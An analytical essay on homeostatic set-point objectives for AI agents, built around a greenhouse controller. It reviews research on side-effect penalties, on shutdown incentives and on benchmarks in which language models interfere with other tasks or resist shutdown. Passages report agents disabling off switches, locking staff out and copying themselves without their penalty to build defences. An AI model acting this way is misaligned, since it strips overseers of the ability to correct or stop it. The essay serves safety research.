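The reply is weaker if the agent has to keep the variables in range forever. A 1% chance of an exit each week compounds to about 41% over a year. If the forecast covers all future time, any constant risk makes an eventual exit certain, so the drive never turns off. The threshold therefore has to apply to a limited period, such as the coming week. The agent must also not have the goal of keeping all its later forecasts below the threshold, because that would give it a reason to prevent next year's disturbances now.

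A threshold also doesn't determine how the agent gets below it. Say a frost raises the forecast to 5%. Running the heater would bring it down to 0.8%, and locking the door would bring it down to 0.2%. Both are below 1%, so the agent may lock the door if that is easier. And if the staff plan to cut the power for a weekend in January, the forecast is far above 1%. An agent that counts a cold greenhouse as a failure even while the agent is off has a reason to stop them. This fits faul_sname's prediction that such agents turn on people at foreseeable moments, but it is bad for one of those moments to be when someone tries to switch the agent off.

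Ruthenis's claim about weakness is right about the thermostat, which the wedged door defeats. But an agent with a threshold isn't necessarily weak, because its simulation and heaters may be as good as the minimiser's even though it uses them less often. Neither side had experiments to show whether training would produce such an agent, so they argued from human examples. faul_sname cited a landlord who would presumably stop renting out property once he had no more use for money, and party leaders who want half the vote but not the highest approval possible. Ruthenis pointed to people who put everything they have into becoming billionaires or winning wars, and faul_sname conceded that some corporations acquire resources without wanting them any less as they get more. Capable agents clearly behave in both ways, so I see no support here for the claim that capability has to turn one kind of behaviour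 into the other.

### Where prevention stops

Some proponents of set-point goals, including Roland Pihlakas, expect an agent to rest once its variables are in range. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas suggests penalising the squared distance from each set point, so that the last bit of correction gains almost nothing. Reducing the distance from 3 to 2.9 lowers the penalty by 0.59, while reducing it from 0.1 to zero lowers the penalty by only 0.01.

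Squaring the penalty can give an agent a strong reason to prevent large errors, even unlikely ones, while giving it little reason to correct small ones. If the penalty is the deviation D in °C, a 1% chance of being 10 °C too cold has an expected penalty of 0.1. If the penalty is D squared, the expected penalty is 1, the same as for being 1 °C too cold with certainty. Pihlakas acknowledges in an addendum that instrumental aims such as "building guarantees against future risks" may have no natural limit.

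Bostrom describes an agent that never stops checking its 32 paperclips, because each check makes success slightly more certain. In his book *Superintelligence*, the goal is a million paperclips, and the agent can't rule out that it only hallucinated making them. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, makes the same point with ten. A paperclip agent finds more work of this kind only by doubting its senses or memory, whereas a greenhouse agent will have more to do anyway because next winter will bring real frosts.

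How much prevention is worthwhile depends on what it costs the agent. Suppose the greenhouse has a 10% chance of a serious loss of temperature control. Each barrier the agent adds, such as a lock or a backup heater, divides the chance by ten and costs 1. The stake is the amount the agent's score would fall if the loss happened, which depends partly on how far ahead the agent counts. With n barriers, the expected total cost is

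n + stake × 0.1 × (1/10)ⁿ

| Barriers | Chance of loss | Total cost, stake 100 | Total cost, stake 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 2 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.1 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3.01 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.001% | 4.001 | 4.1 |

With a stake of 100, only one barrier is worth adding, because a second would save 0.9 and cost 1. With a stake of 10,000, three are worth adding. Each further tenfold rise in the stake adds only one more, so a stake of a billion justifies eight. If barriers cost nothing, every additional one is worth adding, so the agent has no stopping point at any stake.

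These are costs to the agent's score. An objective made up only of D doesn't include fuel, money or the staff's patience, so an agent with that objective may be close to the zero-cost case even when its barriers are expensive for everyone else. The agent has a reason to stop adding barriers when they use up resources it needs to keep its variables in range. For example, if money spent on a fourth lock would otherwise have bought heating fuel, the lock worsens the agent's score by reducing the heat available.

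The tenfold reduction is also optimistic, since a second lock on the same door does nothing about a broken roof pane. Even a few barriers can do harm. An agent that adds only one may have chosen to lock the staff out because a lock and a backup heater scored the same under its objective.

With a threshold of 1%, the agent has to add only one barrier. If extra barriers carry no penalty, it is then indifferent to adding more, so a designer who wants it to stop has to penalize them.

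### The lazy agent and its helper

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that such a penalty would hold the agent back for long. Commenting on Pihlakas's post, Byrnes imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also "lazy", meaning it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its own code there and remove the laziness from the copy. The copy would work tirelessly on the fortress, and the original would get a small benefit for no effort. Byrnes compared this to someone in debt who can't concentrate well enough for a desk job and decides to take Adderall. Byrnes thought that having other objectives wouldn't help, because the AI could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

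The barrier calculation represents laziness as a cost of 1 per barrier. An agent with a stake of 10,000 has a total cost of 4 if it does the work itself. If it instead launches a helper at a cost of 1, and the helper's barriers add nothing to that cost, the total is close to 1. So Byrnes's argument requires only that the helper cost less than the work it replaces.

Pihlakas granted that the scenario sounded plausible and presented set-point goals as necessary but not sufficient for safety. One of several replies was that a request for 100 paperclips doesn't usually mean that 100 must remain in the bin, since authorised people may be meant to take them away. That is a fair point about paperclips, but it doesn't address a greenhouse whose conditions must stay in range forever.

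Pihlakas also rejected the assumption of zero cost. This reply holds if the helper might itself endanger the set point. Suppose launching it costs 1, as before, and it has some chance of causing the loss it was meant to prevent. The helper is then worth launching only if that chance is below 1% for a stake of 100, below 0.03% for a stake of 10,000, and below eight in a billion for a stake of a billion. Agents with more to protect therefore have more reason to distrust a helper.

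An economic model in Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* supports the same conclusion. Under certain designs for self-improvement, a paperclip-making AI may not let more powerful capabilities develop, because it would have the same trouble controlling them that humans have controlling AI. This argument is harder to apply to Byrnes's helper, because a copy of the agent with one block of code switched off should be easier to trust than an entirely new system.

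The reply that powerful agents should have several objectives holds only if the helper's work interferes with at least one of them. A limit on fuel spending would count against a helper that buys generators. Set points for humidity and carbon dioxide might not count against a locked door. Opening the door disturbs both, so adding those set points would give the agent more reasons to lock it.

Diminishing returns are a weaker defence. Pihlakas argued that the helper should eventually stop building walls and turn to something else, or at least attend to its other objectives before continuing. But Bostrom's argument already allows for steeply diminishing returns. A helper with spare resources can attend to its other objectives and then go back to building walls.

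Pihlakas's last reply was that the main agent is liable for whatever its sub-agents do, and that legally nobody should produce sub-agents that run amok. This isn't convincing as a prediction, since liability deters an agent only if the penalties lower its score. But it answers Byrnes better than the other replies do if it is treated as a design requirement. The lazy agent gains from a helper because its aversion covers only its own thoughts and actions. If its objective also penalized the fuel and money used, and the interference caused, by anything working on its behalf, delegating a barrier wouldn't reduce the penalty. The penalty would have to cover contractors the agent hires and people it persuades, as well as copies of its own code.

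## Experiments with agents penalised for changing their surroundings

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested small agents that lost reward whenever their surroundings differed from a reference state. They wanted to prevent harmful side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room, without having to list everything the robot should leave alone. The penalty made each agent a set-point agent, with the reference state as its set point and the whole environment as its variable. Some agents blocked people's changes to the environment or disabled an off switch, depending on which reference state the researchers chose and how they measured distance from it.

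Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β × d(current state, reference state)

where d is the distance between the two states and β sets how heavily it counts.

### Three reference states

Suppose an agent takes over the greenhouse on a morning when the air is at 20 °C. The staff will pick the tomatoes at noon, and a frost will come at night. The researchers compared three reference states, which they call baselines:

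- Starting state: the greenhouse as it was when the agent took over, with warm air and tomatoes on the vine.
- Inaction: the greenhouse as it would be now if the agent had never acted, which means picked after noon and frozen after dark.
- Stepwise inaction: the greenhouse as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at its latest step, with all its earlier actions left in place.

With the starting-state reference, the harvest counts as a departure, so the agent has a reason to keep the staff out. With the inaction reference, the staff also pick the tomatoes in the reference state, so the agent incurs no penalty by letting them. But if the agent saves some seedlings from the frost, it is penalised at every later step because those seedlings are dead in the reference state. It can end the penalty by letting them freeze. The stepwise reference removes this reason to undo the rescue, because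 it penalises the rescue only once, when it happens.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise reference in *Conservative Agency* and pointed out that each choice of reference rests on an assumption about the world. Using the starting state as the reference assumes that things are already arranged as they should be. Using inaction assumes that processes already under way will arrange them that way. The stepwise reference allows people to go on responding to what the agent does.

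### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure Krakovna and colleagues tested is unreachability, or how hard it is to get back to the reference state. It has its maximum value after any irreversible step, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, compares what the agent can still reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(reference, s) − R(current, s), 0)

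Here R(x, s) is γ to the power of the number of steps needed to get from x to s, or zero if no route exists. In a deterministic world with γ = 1, d is the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the reference state but can't reach now.

Turner and colleagues measured goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

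reward = task reward − λ × (total change in attainable scores) / (total attainable after doing nothing)

The experiments usually used 30 randomly generated goals, though five were enough to prevent side effects. The penalty counts both gains and losses, whereas the original version of relative reachability counts only losses.

### The sushi and the pallet

Krakovna and colleagues tested interference in a small grid world with a conveyor belt. A dish of sushi moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent knocks the sushi off the belt on the way.

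With the starting-state reference, agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the penalty counts the meal as damage. With either inaction reference, the agents left the sushi alone almost every time.

The unreachability penalty didn't cause interference even with the starting-state reference. The agent couldn't restore the starting state, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever it did. A greenhouse agent that maximises only the time to first exit is in a similar position once it has left its range. A fixed target gives an agent a reason to interfere only if interfering can still improve its score.

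The sushi test was easy to fail because the agent could take the sushi without any extra steps. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version in which the agent had to take a longer route to interfere. The agent earned extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. It took the sushi in every episode when there was no reference state to show which tasks would have become impossible anyway, and in none when the researchers added an inaction reference. When a neural network estimated the extra reward, the rates were 0.64 per episode without the reference and 0.05 with it.

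Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in a world where a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it. Only the agent with the starting-state reference blocked the pallet. Agents with no penalty, with the inaction reference or with the stepwise reference went to their goal and let it pass.

The 2020 paper also defines an interference incentive formally. Take away the task reward, so that only the side-effects term is left. The agent has an interference incentive if some policy then scores better than the default one, such as doing nothing. In the paper's smallest example, the world moves irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent holds it back. From state 0 both states are reachable, and from state 1 only state 1 is. The agent does better by holding the world in state 0 whenever

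F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that a future task will require each state. At γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless the task for state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as the task for state 0. Krakovna and colleagues proved that comparing with the inaction reference removes the incentive in deterministic worlds. They left the random case open. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should let those accidents happen without breaking the vase itself in the other 90% of cases, and outside a simulation it is unclear how to compute a reference that separates them.

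### The rescued vase

In another of the 2018 tests, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With the inaction reference, many agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. If the penalty for the rescued vase is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, an agent that puts it back avoids up to 15 in penalties and keeps the 50.

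Some versions with the inaction reference avoided this. With γ = 1 and a penalty on losses alone, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty because the agent can reverse it, so the agent has no penalty to remove by putting the vase back. All the agents with the stepwise reference kept the vase safe, as did those with the starting-state reference, in which the vase is intact. Turner and colleagues' own vase test gave consistent results.

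### The off switch

Turner and colleagues also built a world in which the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch. The agent can't reach its goal in two steps, so the best outcome is for it to leave the task unfinished. An agent with no penalty disabled the switch.

An agent using full attainable utility preservation with the stepwise reference left the off switch alone. If the agent does nothing, it is soon turned off and can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so staying on counts as a large change and is penalised. An agent penalised only for losing the ability to pursue these goals disabled the switch, because staying on increases that ability. An agent using relative reachability with the inaction reference also disabled the switch, for the same reason.

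The agent also has to look far enough ahead for the penalty to deter it from disabling its off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to be on, worth 1 per step, and γ is 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, the difference is only 1, since it could still disable the switch at the next step. Turner and colleagues therefore simulate doing nothing for several further steps after each option. The agent is still on at the end of the simulation in which it disabled the switch and off at the end of the other, so the penalty is much larger. A version without these simulations disabled the switch.

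The two groups got different results with the starting-state reference. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent with this reference disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, every agent with it left the switch alone, and they thought this was probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. The results may differ partly because Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the best behaviour for each penalty and environment, while Turner and colleagues compared their variants at λ = 0.67. A strong enough penalty can make an agent give up on the task, which leaves it no reason to disable the switch. With λ above 1, Turner and colleagues' learning agent never finished a task by reaching the goal, because doing so was worth 1 − λ, which is negative.

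| Reference | Sushi and pallet | Rescued vase | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Took the sushi and blocked the pallet | Kept safe | Left alone in Krakovna and colleagues' tests; disabled in Turner and colleagues' unless λ was above 1 |
| Inaction | Left both alone | Put back on the belt in most versions | Left alone if the penalty covered gains and losses; disabled if it covered only losses |
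| Stepwise inaction | Left both alone | Kept safe | Left alone if the penalty covered gains and losses and the agent simulated further steps; otherwise disabled |

The table covers relative reachability and attainable utility. The experiments used toy worlds, and most of Turner and colleagues' agents planned with a perfect model of their world, so the results are evidence about incentives rather than about how large trained systems behave. The off-switch results also depend on how the researchers represent shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues noted that their result for the inaction reference did not hold in another grid world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

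### Larger worlds and later objections

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested agents in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. One agent lost reward for each cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks where little changed unless the agent acted, it caused few side effects. In the fourth, where new cells kept appearing at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. An agent trained with attainable utility preservation earned 111% of an unpenalised agent's reward in that task, with 39% of the side effects. The experiment supports the complaint about starting-state references in a changing world, although the agent failed at its task and did not manage to hold the world still.

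In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also criticised the stepwise reference, using the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. They recommended going back to the inaction reference and rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that an agent would lose reward if it put a rescued vase back on the belt.

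Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) objected in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent shutdown, because it keeps earning reward after the task is done. A greenhouse agent that earns a reward of 1 for every step its variables are in range has the same reason.

Lindner and colleagues also argued that doing nothing is a poor baseline for any task that needs continuous control. A car on a motorway crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had described a related problem in 2018, in which an agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car if doing nothing would lead to a crash at every moment. Likewise, an agent whose effects are measured against an unheated greenhouse could ruin the seedlings on a January night without penalty, since the frost would have killed them anyway.

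Later researchers have used different references. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise version, for much the same reasons as Turner and colleagues. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables and penalises any difference from the starting state in the others. An agent trained this way to control greenhouse temperature would lose reward whenever the staff moved a pot.

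Recent tests on language models measure interference without giving the model a reference state to preserve. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models tasks that needed a resource another task was already using. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and made the other one fail. For example, GPT-5.5 shut down a running service to free a graphics processor for a training job. Telling agents not to affect existing tasks reduced this interference but didn't end it. These agents interfered because another task was using a resource they needed, so the results add to the concern about interference but don't test the explanation from the sushi world.

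*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the reference state with a list of changes the user authorised. Across 11 models doing office tasks, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first. The rate in the other tasks was 8.4%.

### Frost, staff and a fixed target

Whether a change is permitted matters in the greenhouse because the agent should resist the frost but not the staff. The starting-state reference gives it a reason to resist both, while the inaction reference gives it no reason to resist either. The instruction "Keep the air at 18 to 22 °C forever" works like a starting-state reference for a single variable, so it also gives the agent a reason to resist the staff.

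Suppose the staff want to chill the greenhouse to 12 °C for 48 hours to kill a pest. Measured from the fixed range, D is 6 for each of those hours, or 288 in total, the same as for an unplanned cold spell of the same depth and length. If the agent receives a penalty of 10 for disabling the control panel, it is still 278 better off disabling it to prevent the chilling.

Lindner and colleagues mention replacing the do-nothing reference with a policy that experts know to be safe. For the greenhouse, this could be an ordinary thermostat that follows the panel. The reference would then be 12 °C during the pest treatment and 18 to 22 °C the rest of the time, and the agent would gain nothing by keeping the air warm against the staff's wishes. But the reference has to include the targets the staff would have entered if the agent had left the panel alone. If it uses only the targets they actually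 enter, an agent that disables the panel can keep holding 20 °C with D at zero.

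## What the agent's objective says about being switched off

An objective defined only for the time the agent is running still gives some score to the time after it is switched off, even if nobody chose that score. How that score compares with the score for continuing to run determines whether a set-point agent has a reason to guard its off switch, use it or ignore it.

### The value of staying on

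Suppose the agent scores u_on at each step while it runs and u_off at each step in the off state. After each step there is a chance h, the hazard, that someone switches it off for good. The chance that it is still running at step t is then (1 − h) to the power t, so its expected score at that step is

u_off + (u_on − u_off)(1 − h)^t

Multiplying by γ to the power t and adding up all the steps gives

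value = u_off/(1 − γ) + (u_on − u_off)/(1 − γ(1 − h))

The first term is what the agent would get if it were off from the start, and the hazard doesn't affect it. The second term is the difference between the two scores, multiplied by the expected discounted number of steps the agent runs. At γ = 0.99 that number is 100 if nobody ever switches the agent off, about 50 if h is 0.01, and 1 if switch-off is certain after the first step.

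If u_on is higher than u_off, the agent gains by lowering the hazard h, so it has a reason to avoid switch-off. If u_on is lower, the agent gains by raising h. If the two are equal, h has no effect on the agent's objective, so the agent is indifferent to it.

How much the agent gains by disabling the switch also depends on the difference between its scores when running and when off. With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, an agent that scores 1 while running and 0 when off raises its value from about 50 to 100 by disabling the switch. If the off state scores 0.9 instead, the value rises only from 95 to 100.

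The formula treats both scores as constants, but a real greenhouse has good and bad weeks. When the scores vary, the agent has to compare the total score it expects if it stays on with the total it expects if it is switched off.

### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that whether an agent avoids death can depend on the sign of its rewards. They studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent that no computer could run. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. If the only possible readings are warm and cold, and AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, then 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting.

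They show that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody has to program that zero, because the agent's total includes no rewards after its death, which has the same effect as adding zeros.

Two of their theorems concern an agent that already knows how its environment works. Both assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value.

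- Theorem 7: if rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action is worth 0, and some other action is worth more than 0.
- Theorem 8: if rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent will take a fatal action whenever one is available. The fatal action is worth 0, and every action that isn't fatal is worth less.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't normally change what an agent does. If the run never ends, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers every policy's total by the same amount. But if the agent can die, the reward for death stays at 0 while the other rewards shift from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, so death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best. In the formula, the shift lowers u_on by 1 and leaves u_off unchanged. A designer can prevent this reversal by giving the agent an explicit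 death state and shifting that state's reward along with the others.

The theorems cover only certain and immediate death. The formula extends the reasoning to a small chance of death at every step, but only when scores are constant.

The h in the formula is also the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. Martin and colleagues prove that when AIXI must learn about a computable but dangerous environment, its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is. Each step it survives is evidence that the environment is safe, and only its own death would be evidence against this. A greenhouse agent that learned in this way would estimate less and less benefit from guarding its switch, even if the staff were as likely as ever to use it. It could still predict that an untried action, such as cutting its own power, would be fatal.

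The sign of the reward also affects trained systems. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) warns that users may not realise how the standard practice of assigning a value of zero after an episode ends biases the agent. If rewards are positive, the agent may avoid ending the episode even when ending it means success.

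*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that, among agents trained to copy an expert, those with only positive rewards failed to learn the task in every environment and always ran until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. Where the episode could end in other ways, agents with negative rewards finished sooner than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often.

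*DERAIL* (2020) has two tests for this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so a learning method that always favours early endings does badly in the first and well in the second.

### Four ways to score a switched-off greenhouse

Suppose that in winter, while the agent runs, the air is in range 90% of the time and the average deviation is 0.1 °C. With the heater off, the air averages 10 °C below the range. As before, γ is 0.99 and h is 0.01.

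**Reward while in range.** The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in range and nothing after switch-off, so u_on is 0.9 and u_off is 0. Its value is about 45, and disabling the switch would double that to 90. The agent has the same reason to resist being replaced by a better controller, because it gets no reward for the steps its successor keeps in range.

**Penalty while running.** The agent loses D at each step and nothing after switch-off. Here u_on is −0.1 and u_off is 0. The agent's value is about −5, or −10 if nobody ever switches it off, but −0.1 if someone switches it off after the first step, so it does better by being switched off early. The greenhouse would then freeze, but this objective scores a frozen greenhouse with the agent off the same as a perfect one. The better the agent does its job, the less reason it has to quit, and if it could hold D at zero forever it would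 have no preference.

**Reduction reward.** The agent earns the fall in deviation at each step and nothing after switch-off. Metoyer's formula for a run that stops gives the last deviation the same weight as if it lasted forever, so switching the agent off has the effect of freezing the deviation at its last value. What the agent gains by staying on is therefore

D(now) − (1 − γ)[D(1 step ahead) + γD(2 steps ahead) + γ²D(3 steps ahead) + …]

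The part after the minus sign is a weighted average of future deviations. If the air is in range now, D(now) is zero and the agent can't gain by staying on. It does best if someone switches it off before the next cold spell.

If the air is 3 °C too cold and the heater can add 1 °C per step, the weighted average deviation is about 0.13 and the agent gains about 2.87 by staying on. So it has a reason to warm the greenhouse before being switched off. If the staff switch it off at random moments, it loses nothing on average, because the average deviation at a random moment is 0.1, the same as the deviation it expects later.

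Recording the off state as D = 0, a small programming choice, can change this. An agent at 15 °C then earns a reward of 3 at once for being switched off, while warming the air step by step earns at most 2.97 because the later rewards are discounted.

If the objective depends on the real temperature, the agent loses D at each step whether or not it is running. With u_on at −0.1 and u_off at −10, the agent's value is about −502 if the switch works and −10 if the switch is disabled, so the agent has a strong reason to disable the switch.

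| Scoring rule | If the greenhouse freezes without the agent | If a backup holds the air equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Pay while in range | Avoids switch-off | Avoids switch-off |
| Penalty while running | Seeks switch-off | Seeks switch-off |
| Reduction reward | Seeks it when the air is in range; avoids it while there is a deviation it can correct | The same |
| Real temperature | Avoids switch-off | Doesn't care |

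Having a backup in the greenhouse changes the result only under the real-temperature rule. This rule is also the closest to what most owners want, since frost kills tomatoes whether or not the agent is running. If the staff bring in a controller that holds the average deviation at 0.05 °C, being switched off scores better than continuing to run, so the agent has a reason to let them replace it.

Usually, though, people install a greenhouse agent because the greenhouse does worse without one. An accurate objective then gives the agent a reason to stay on, and that reason gets stronger as the agent gets better at its job. A designer can't remove the reason just by describing the owner's wishes about temperature more carefully. Apart from those wishes, owners also want the switch to work on the day they decide to save fuel or let the greenhouse freeze.

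Under the real-temperature rule, the agent also gains from anything that improves the off state, so a simple precaution is to install a plain backup thermostat that takes over when the agent stops. If the backup held the average deviation at 0.1 °C, it would raise the agent's value from −502 to −10, exactly as much as disabling the switch would. The agent would then gain nothing by tampering with the switch. This doesn't help if the staff are switching the agent off to let the greenhouse cool, because they would have to turn off the backup too. An agent that understands the staff might also prefer to have no backup, if the prospect of a frozen crop keeps them from using the switch.

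The real-temperature rule takes extra work to implement, because a training episode that stops at switch-off leaves no later temperatures to score. The designer has to either keep the simulation running without the agent and score the agent on the temperatures that follow, or add a final penalty that estimates that score. A designer who does neither ends up with one of the other three rules.

### When the variable is the agent's own condition

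Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", as living organisms do. They propose drawing on soft robotics to build a new class of machines that regulate their own condition. They think such machines might have something equivalent to feelings and would work better across a range of environments.

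An agent built this way has survival as part of its final goal, so it doesn't need an instrumental reason to survive. A backup thermostat can keep the tomatoes warm, but the goal also requires this particular agent to stay in working order, and no backup can substitute for that. If being off counts as the worst possible condition under the objective, u_on is higher than u_off no matter how well the rest of the world is doing.

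The designer's choice of variable still matters, because a set point for the agent's own condition makes survival the goal only if being off counts as a deviation. For example, a robot's set point might be a battery charge between 50% and 90%. If the robot is switched off at 80%, its charge may be nearly the same a week later, whereas running drains the battery. If the objective still counts the actual charge after switch-off, being off may score better than running.

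In Yoshida and Man's simulations, agents had to maintain their own energy. In one environment, energy fell by 0.003 per step and a meal added 0.1, so an agent that started at its set point of 0 and found no food would reach the lower limit of −1 after about 333 steps. In another, an agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move and had to wait for its partner to feed it. Yoshida and Man use the term "vulnerability" to mean that an agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. This gives the agent a reason to stay well away from the limits of its range.

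Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) develop the idea further in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, where "mortal" agents drift towards terminal states unless they act to prevent it. In the paper, a state is terminal if the agent can't get out of it by itself, even if someone else could restore the agent. Being turned off with an ordinary off switch fits this definition. To last as long as possible, a mortal agent should maximise its "empowerment", meaning its capacity to influence what happens next, which is zero in a terminal state. So these agents have a reason to avoid being switched off and to extend their control over their surroundings.

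Christov-Moore and colleagues nevertheless think this could lead to trustworthy AI. Other agents affect which futures remain open, so a vulnerable agent that thinks far ahead may do best by helping them, and might come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. They acknowledge that an agent can gain options in the short term by restricting others, but think this often backfires in the long run. The argument is weakest for whoever controls the off switch, because that person can close off all of the agent's futures at once. The agent has a reason to cooperate with people who keep it running, but that isn't a reason to let them stop it.

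Yoshida and Man also found that self-regulation alone did not lead an agent to care for others. In their experiment, one agent could eat food or pass it to a partner that had none. An agent that regulated only its own energy rarely passed any, even when it could observe that its partner was hungry. It shared once they added half of the partner's deviation to its own. In this simple world, eating was always better for the agent's own energy, so the experiment doesn't cover cases in which the agents need each other.

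Episodes ended if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps in a row. If training assigns no value to anything after the episode ends, as is standard, this rule gives a well-fed agent with a reduction reward no reason to keep its partner fed, because it loses nothing when its partner starves.

Tests on language models also distinguish an agent's concern for itself from its concern for its task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, gave 15 models decisions about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Resistance in which agents cited their own fate fell only when the consequence was made milder, for instance by restricting the agent instead of deleting it. Four other changes reduced resistance in which agents cited the task. The reasons a model gives may not drive its behaviour, but the two kinds of resistance did respond to different changes.

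A model with an energy level to maintain doesn't always put it first. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which one agent attacked another and gave its own low energy as the reason. But when the researchers told agents to fetch treasure at some risk to their survival, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so every time.

### Preventing the button press, or causing it

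In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems about why it is hard to design a competent agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. Thorstad's version of the problem leaves out the requirement not to cause shutdown, since it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The requirement is worth keeping for set-point agents, because two of the four greenhouse rules can give the agent a reason to seek shutdown when nothing is wrong.

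In Thornley's setting, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause a press. For example, the chance of a press might be 1% if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent's choice changes only these chances, not what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed. Thornley's First Theorem is that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one.

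The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the first.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between prospects it likes equally.
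- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

The proof follows the same reasoning as the value formula but doesn't need numerical scores. Trying to prevent the press moves 0.9 percentage points of probability from "pressed" to "unpressed". An agent that prefers "unpressed" also prefers a higher chance of it, so it tries to prevent the press. Even a slight preference is enough, because tampering requires no sacrifice in this setting. Another of Thornley's theorems covers agents patient enough to make a sacrifice in order to tamper.

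Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, and that the request can change those preferences. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. A shutdown request is also evidence that continuing may have bad results, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to defying them.

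These points apply to a set-point agent only in some cases. If the staff ask to switch it off because the heater is about to fail and ruin the greenhouse, their request should change the agent's temperature forecast, and so its preference. If they only want to save fuel, the request gives the agent no reason to expect worse temperatures if it keeps running, and an objective consisting only of D gives no weight to their wishes. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on the agent having some goal besides its set points.

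A designer might instead try to make the agent indifferent to being switched off by giving the off state exactly the right score. Thornley's Second Theorem shows why this is fragile. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Between two runs of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most six.

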